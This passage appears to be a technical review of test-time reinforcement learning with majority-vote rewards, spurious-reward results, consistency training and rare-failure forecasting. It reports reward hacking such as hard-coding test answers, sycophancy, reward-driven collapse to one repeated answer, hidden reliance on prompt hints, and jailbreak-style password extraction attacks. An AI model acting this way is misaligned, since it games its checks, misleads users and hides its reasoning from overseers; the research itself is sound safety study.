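| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

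Accuracy rose in all but two cases. Single responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate than its majority vote had been before training, so the model did more than learn to repeat its earlier majority answers. On MATH-500, its accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the same questions with the true answers.

Some of the gain from TTRL may come from the model learning to finish its answers and stop, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math scored 25.9% on the easiest of the five levels of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level, so difficulty alone cannot explain its errors. TTRL raised its score on the easiest level to 71.2% and shortened its responses there from 2,339 to 624 tokens, with a limit of 3,072.

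### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12. The model answers 15 in half of its responses, 12 in 30%, and other numbers in the remaining 20%. Out of 64 responses, about 32 give 15 and 19 give 12. The pseudo-label is therefore 15, and the 19 correct responses get no reward.

Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer relative to every other answer. After one round, the model gives the answer 15 in 67% of responses and 12 in 20%. After three rounds, the figures are 89% and 7%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, a 2025 paper on self-rewarding reinforcement learning, proves more generally that the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

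Collecting more votes does not help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong majority. The model may favour a wrong answer overall, or it may favour the right answer but produce an unlucky sample. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that a response is right. The chance that m votes produce a different majority from an unlimited number of votes is at most

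exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

Adding votes makes the majority more likely to be right if ρ, the chance that a single vote is right, is above one half, and more likely to be wrong if ρ is below one half. If ρ is 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time with five votes and about 95% of the time with 65. If ρ is 0.4, it is wrong that often. Wang and colleagues' training method gives less influence to uncertain votes, and it matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 tests. They acknowledge that, without outside information, it generally cannot detect that a confident majority is wrong.

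Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong pseudo-label still gives many responses the right reward. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were. Its wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the pseudo-label and correctly got a reward of 0. But high reward accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and appears in 10 of 64 responses, while 5 responses give the right answer and 49 give other wrong answers. Then 77% of the rewards are correct, but every response with a reward of 1 is wrong.

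A better explanation is that a question's own label has little effect on how the model later answers it. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each update sums the changes from a whole batch of questions. They estimate that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

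The effect of wrong labels depends on whether their errors point in a common direction. Suppose each question contributes a useful change of size 1 in a shared direction, and 36% of questions have wrong labels, each of which adds an error of size 5. With B questions, the useful changes sum to B. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of 5√(0.36B) = 3√B. That is 30% of the useful change with 100 questions and 10% with 900. If all the errors point the same way, their sum is 1.8B, which exceeds the useful change at any batch size.

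Wilson and colleagues compared the average update from majority votes with the update from true answers in five Qwen and Llama models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Flipping up to 30% of the true rewards at random did not change the update's direction, but flipping the same share by a rule common to all questions did. Majority voting should therefore fail on widely shared misconceptions.

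This result applies to a single update, but over a full training run, the model trained on true answers still ended ahead. The argument is also weaker for small test sets that are reused many times in training. In one Qwen model, the shared direction became dominant only at around 37 to 50 questions. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and Zuo and colleagues went through them 80 times.

### Collapse to a single answer

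*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward on larger sets of training questions and tested the model on other questions. At its best, training roughly doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With two of the three training sets, peak accuracy matched the accuracy from training with true answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while agreement among the model's answers suddenly increased. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the maximum reward because its answers to each question all match. Accuracy also collapsed on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes through the data.

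*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. The model also derived the right formula for a question about a rotating wheel, but again answered 0.

Wrong pseudo-labels seem to drive the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), pseudo-label accuracy fell steadily before the model's performance did, and removing the wrong pseudo-labels kept training stable. Identifying them required the true answers, so this fix can't be used on unlabelled data.

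Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on small test sets. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each question. All its responses then get the same reward, so GRPO and similar algorithms have nothing left to reinforce. But single-response accuracy overstates the benefit of training, since the accuracy of a majority vote over 32 responses showed only limited improvement.

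They tried three ways to prevent collapse on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** Labels for 1% of the problems, or about 174, were enough to find a good stopping point.
- **Fixing the pseudo-labels.** Taking all the votes from the original model kept training stable, with similar accuracy.
- **Using easier questions.** Training on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities delayed the collapse, and required no labels.

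The third remedy relies on the link between agreement and accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the most frequent answers were mostly right, the rarest were mostly wrong, and those in between were unreliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a pseudo-label only when agreement is strong. Other methods use more evidence. *Co-rewarding* (2025) adds rephrased questions, which kept voting accuracy stable on three Qwen models where plain majority voting collapsed. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools, which can overturn a popular wrong answer.

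### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that a large gain in accuracy does not prove that the reward was informative. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with five different rewards.

| Responses that get a reward | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| Those with the true answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
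| Those with a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Each response with probability ½ | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

For the third row, they kept only questions whose majority answer was wrong and rewarded that answer, as in the worked example. Accuracy on other questions still rose almost as much as it did when they rewarded true answers. Majority voting beat random rewards by only 5.7 points.

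The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, the four rewards other than the true answer changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and often found no gain outside the Qwen family. However, Zuo and colleagues reported gains for Llama models, so the result may depend on training settings as well as the model.

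Random rewards may help partly by making Qwen2.5-Math-7B write code more often. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. Training raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%, even with uninformative rewards. But if those two accuracies stayed the same, using code in every response would raise overall accuracy by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. Some other change must explain the rest of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

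The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which limits how much one GRPO update can change a response's probability. If the limit is 20%, for example, an update can raise a probability of 0.02 only to 0.024, but the limit never restricts a rise from 0.9, because a 20% increase would give 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to do, even when rewards are random.

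Others disagree, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two rival explanations. One is that the model had seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorisation. The other is that stronger models benefit more, and that the effect of clipping is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's responses are.

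Contamination cannot be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve a maths problem. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The training questions contained no mathematics, so the model must already have had abilities it was not using.

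Tests of majority voting therefore need comparisons with random rewards and with a well-prompted baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. The gradient comparisons by Wilson and colleagues are better evidence that majority votes carry information, since the gradients from random rewards have no average direction.

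### The same response with and without a cue

Developers can also train a model for consistency to remove a particular bias. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's opinion even when the opinion is wrong, so a hint in the prompt can change its answer. A jailbreak is text added to a harmful request to make the model comply. Developers can write a clean prompt and a wrapped version that adds the hint or the jailbreak, then train the model to treat both alike.

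For example, the clean prompt might ask for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In the wrapped prompt, the user says it is 14 and asks if that is right. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), introduced by Chua and colleagues in 2024, first samples a response y to the clean prompt. It then fine-tunes the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt, by minimising

−log p(y | wrapped prompt).

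Irpan and colleagues added a second method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the model's internal activations instead of its responses. Write h(ℓ, t) for the activations at layer ℓ and token t. Training minimises the squared distance

Σ |h(ℓ, t; wrapped) − h(ℓ, t; clean)|²

over layers and prompt tokens, with the clean activations held fixed. BCT has to generate a response to every clean prompt, while ACT only has to process the two prompts. But ACT requires access to the model's activations and a way to match up tokens in the two prompts.

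Both methods are forms of consistency regularisation in which the transformation is the added text and the target is the model's own behaviour on clean prompts. If the model is right on 80% of clean questions and 50% of questions with the added text, making its responses perfectly consistent with its clean ones would give 80% on both.

Irpan and colleagues report that such training makes models less sycophantic and harder to jailbreak. Africa and Mani (2026) point out in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that these models already gave mostly non-sycophantic responses to clean prompts. A model that behaved badly on clean prompts would learn to copy that behaviour.

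### Seven methods on 108 models

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and showed one of four behaviours:

- **Reward hacking.** The model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by hard-coding the answers to test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment.** After fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips, the model behaves harmfully in general.
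- **Sycophancy.** The model confirms users' wrong answers to problems about greatest common divisors.
- **Spurious correlations.** The model rates restaurant reviews partly by an irrelevant feature, such as whether they mention the ambience.

Besides BCT and ACT, they tested five methods that generate pseudo-labels for further fine-tuning. The first picks the response that the model gives the highest probability, and the second uses a separate ranking model to choose among responses generated in different ways. The third keeps a response only if it agrees with the model's response in another format. In the fourth, the model revises its own draft, and in the fifth, it scores its own response.

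The table shows the share of runs, pooled across methods, in which the behaviour became less common, and the average percentage-point change in its frequency for ACT and BCT.

| Behaviour | Runs with a reduction | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
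| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The general pattern is clear, but the reported p-values probably overstate its certainty. They assume that the runs are independent, but many runs started from similar models. The paper also states a total of 602 runs, but its counts for the four behaviours add up to 682.

In one of the prompt pairs for emergent misalignment, the clean prompt asks whether to leave a small emergency fund in a savings account, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. A good adviser might answer the two differently. Training a model to ignore the added sentence may reduce risky advice, but it also teaches the model to disregard relevant information.

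### Why sycophancy increased

Africa and Mani first consider methods that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. They prove that this selection makes misbehaviour more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to be bad, and less common if the reverse is true. For example, if 60% of responses are sycophantic and these always outscore the rest, the best of three is sycophantic with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the probability stays at 60%.

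In most of their measurements, the rate of misbehaviour differed by less than 10 points between low and high scores. In a reward-hacking test, training on a single unselected response worked about as well as training on the best of up to 16. They conclude that the main cause is probably a shift in the distribution of responses. The pseudo-labels differ from the model's usual outputs, and training on them changes its behaviour whichever response the method selects.

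A control experiment supports this for two of the behaviours. Fine-tuning on one ordinary response per prompt, with no scoring, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, whereas choosing the most probable response raised it by 4.2 points and revising a draft raised it by 7.8.

Africa and Mani therefore blame selection and scoring for the increase in sycophancy. That cannot be the full explanation, because the method that revises a draft does not choose among candidates, and neither do BCT and ACT, which had some of the largest increases. For BCT and ACT, the simpler explanation is that the models were already sycophantic on clean prompts.

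They also suggest that consistency training strengthens stable behaviours and weakens unstable ones. Agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works for any question, whereas reward hacks depend on the details of the task. In support of this, they found that pseudo-labels from an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison shows that reward hacks are more varied, but it does not directly test whether a single model's behaviour is stable when its prompt changes.

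The increase in sycophancy may matter less for finished products. It averaged 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and was close to zero in the versions already trained on human feedback. But a model that showed less of one kind of misbehaviour was not necessarily safer overall. On a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. In exploratory tests on 70-billion-parameter models, with one run per setting, reward hacking increased instead of falling. Africa and Mani recommend that developers test for misbehaviour again after consistency training, at the scale they intend to deploy.

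### Matching rates instead of responses

BCT can also make a model's use of hints harder to detect from its written reasoning. The response to the clean prompt never mentions the hint, so BCT trains the model not to mention it either, and the model may continue to follow hints without saying so.

Rate-matching consistency training (2026) addresses this by comparing only how often a particular outcome occurs. Suppose the model chooses answer B in 30% of responses to the clean prompt and in 70% when the user hints at B. Let r be the rate with the hint and r₀ the rate without it. The method aims to minimise

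(r − r₀)².

With the hint, responses that choose B get a negative reward and the others get a positive one, both in proportion to the 40-point gap. As the gap closes, the rewards shrink to zero. The rest of the response can contain anything, including a statement that the user suggested B.

The method's developers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B on one type of hint and tested them on six. BCT had the larger effect on the hint used in training. On the other five, rate matching did about as well as BCT for Llama and better for GPT-OSS. BCT made both models much less likely to mention a hint that had changed their answer. Rate matching did not significantly reduce such mentions for any of the five new hints, although GPT-OSS mentioned the training hint less often.

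Rate matching used only 64 question pairs but sampled 128 responses to each prompt, or 16,384 in total. BCT used 4,096 training examples, and the developers estimate that rate matching takes about four times as much computation. The rate-matching objective is also at its minimum whenever the two rates are equal, even if the model chooses a wrong answer in 90% of responses both with and without the hint.

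### Training models to fail predictably

A developer may also want a model's behaviour on a small test set to be consistent with its behaviour on a much larger deployment set. Rare failures make this difficult, because the worst inputs may not appear in testing. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) fine-tune the model so that its highest risk scores in testing predict its highest scores in deployment.

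They use a forecasting method by Jones and colleagues (2025) that gives each input a risk score for how close the model comes to failure, such as the probability that it reveals a secret. The method plots the highest test scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fits a straight line and extends it to the size of the deployment.

Suppose developers test 1,000 prompts and the model will receive a million in deployment. If the score rises by 1 each time prompts become ten times rarer, the highest test score is about 3, and developers would forecast a highest score of 6 in deployment. But suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a different kind and scores 9. The test set will probably contain none of these, while deployment will contain about 100, so the forecast is 3 too low.

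No method that sees only the common prompts can correct this if their scores say little about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set, and minimise

Σⱼ wⱼ (forecast of the j-th highest deployment score − actual score)²,

where the weights wⱼ cover deployments of different sizes. The inputs need no labels, provided that the developer can compute a risk score for each one.

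When a forecast is too low, the model could lower this loss by raising its test scores to match, which would make it more dangerous. In one run without protection against this, the highest probability of revealing the secret rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses a score's gradient only when following it would lower that score.

The language-model experiment is a game in which the model must not reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts are strong attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contains none, and a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. On new passwords, training the model to agree with itself reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training it only to lower the risk reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. Both methods lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

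In a second experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in a grid while avoiding rare traps. At first, the new method did no better than ordinary training for higher returns, with factors of 14 and 15 respectively. After the researchers also corrected each forecast using its past errors, the factors were 52 and 26.

Those experiments drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried a shifted version of the password game, with test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the other families. The shift raised the original model's squared error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same split reduced the error by a factor of 58.7, almost the same as without the shift (60.6), but the remaining error was larger, at about 0.24 compared with 0.05.

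The shifted test shows that training can compensate for a difference between testing and deployment when developers have samples from both, even if they don't describe the shift mathematically. But the final test used the same families of deployment prompts as the training data, and only the passwords were new, so it doesn't show that the forecast would remain accurate if users invented a new kind of attack. A harder test would leave one family out of training and include it only in the final deployment set.
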